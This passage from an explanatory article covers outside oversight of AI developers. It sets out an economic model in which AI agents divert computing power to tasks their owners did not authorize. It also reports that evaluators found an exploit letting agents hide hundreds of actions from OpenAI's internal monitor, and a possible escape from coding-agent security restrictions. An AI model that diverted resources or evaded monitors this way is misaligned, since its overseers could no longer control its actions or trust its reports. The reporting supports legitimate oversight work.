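Checking also costs money, and extra checks may bring less benefit than a single company would expect. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which AI agents divert computing power from useful work to tasks their owners didn't authorize, and owners can pay for verification that discourages this. If every firm verifies more, useful AI work expands, firms compete for workers, and wages rise. Useful work then becomes less profitable, which weakens the agents' own incentive to do it and offsets part of the gain. More spending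 on verification therefore needn't make people better off, although a small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification can. These results are theoretical. In an exploratory exercise, Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible figures, and their central estimates implied relatively little diversion, but the models were estimating the behavior of systems like themselves.

### The evaluators that AI developers promised

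In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Ghaffary reported that Anthropic planned to give them access comparable to that of its own employees. By late November some of these evaluators had started work.

Outsiders had examined these companies before, on stricter terms. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the model, its raw written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire, and METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. An outsider can still add something when the developer supplies the evidence. In May, METR concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. One of its objections was that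 Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size and questions, and because people find such things hard to judge accurately. Readers of the risk report alone might not have discounted the survey, but METR couldn't replace it with a better one.

Testing the developer's systems directly meets the independence condition better, because the result depends on how the systems behave rather than on the developer's account of them. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for ways around its monitoring of internal agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. They also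 found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI told the researchers that it had since fixed every vulnerability in its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. The public received a broad summary of the 61-page report given to OpenAI.

The agreements since then differ in how much the evaluators can see and who decides what becomes public.

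| Evaluator | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't reveal the redactions themselves |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people with access close to that of Anthropic's risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
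| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to what the two chief executives promised. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks, and that the company compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in large banks. But a bank can't choose its regulator, and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report,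 notes experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Reuters had also reported that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets, although Anthropic had since become more open.

Evaluators' financial ties to developers are a separate problem. Anthropic will pay directly for the work of Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment from developers and reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. This puts it in a better position than Gujarat's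 auditors were in, although it still needs developers to give it access next time.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they get far less access than an employee. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI made similar criticisms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week there he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in full.

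METR's agreement with OpenAI shows why it matters who decides what an evaluator can sample. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities and sample the model's saved versions and transcripts, which is much better than receiving examples that OpenAI picked. But the agreement covers only that run, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader survey. If the agents misbehaved in another run, or during ordinary work inside the company, METR could sample this run perfectly and still miss it.

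Apollo's terms handle missing information more cleverly. Apollo can't publish a finding that rests on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers then know that OpenAI wouldn't confirm a particular piece of information and can be suspicious, whereas the freight company's trustees couldn't be suspicious about entries they had never heard of.
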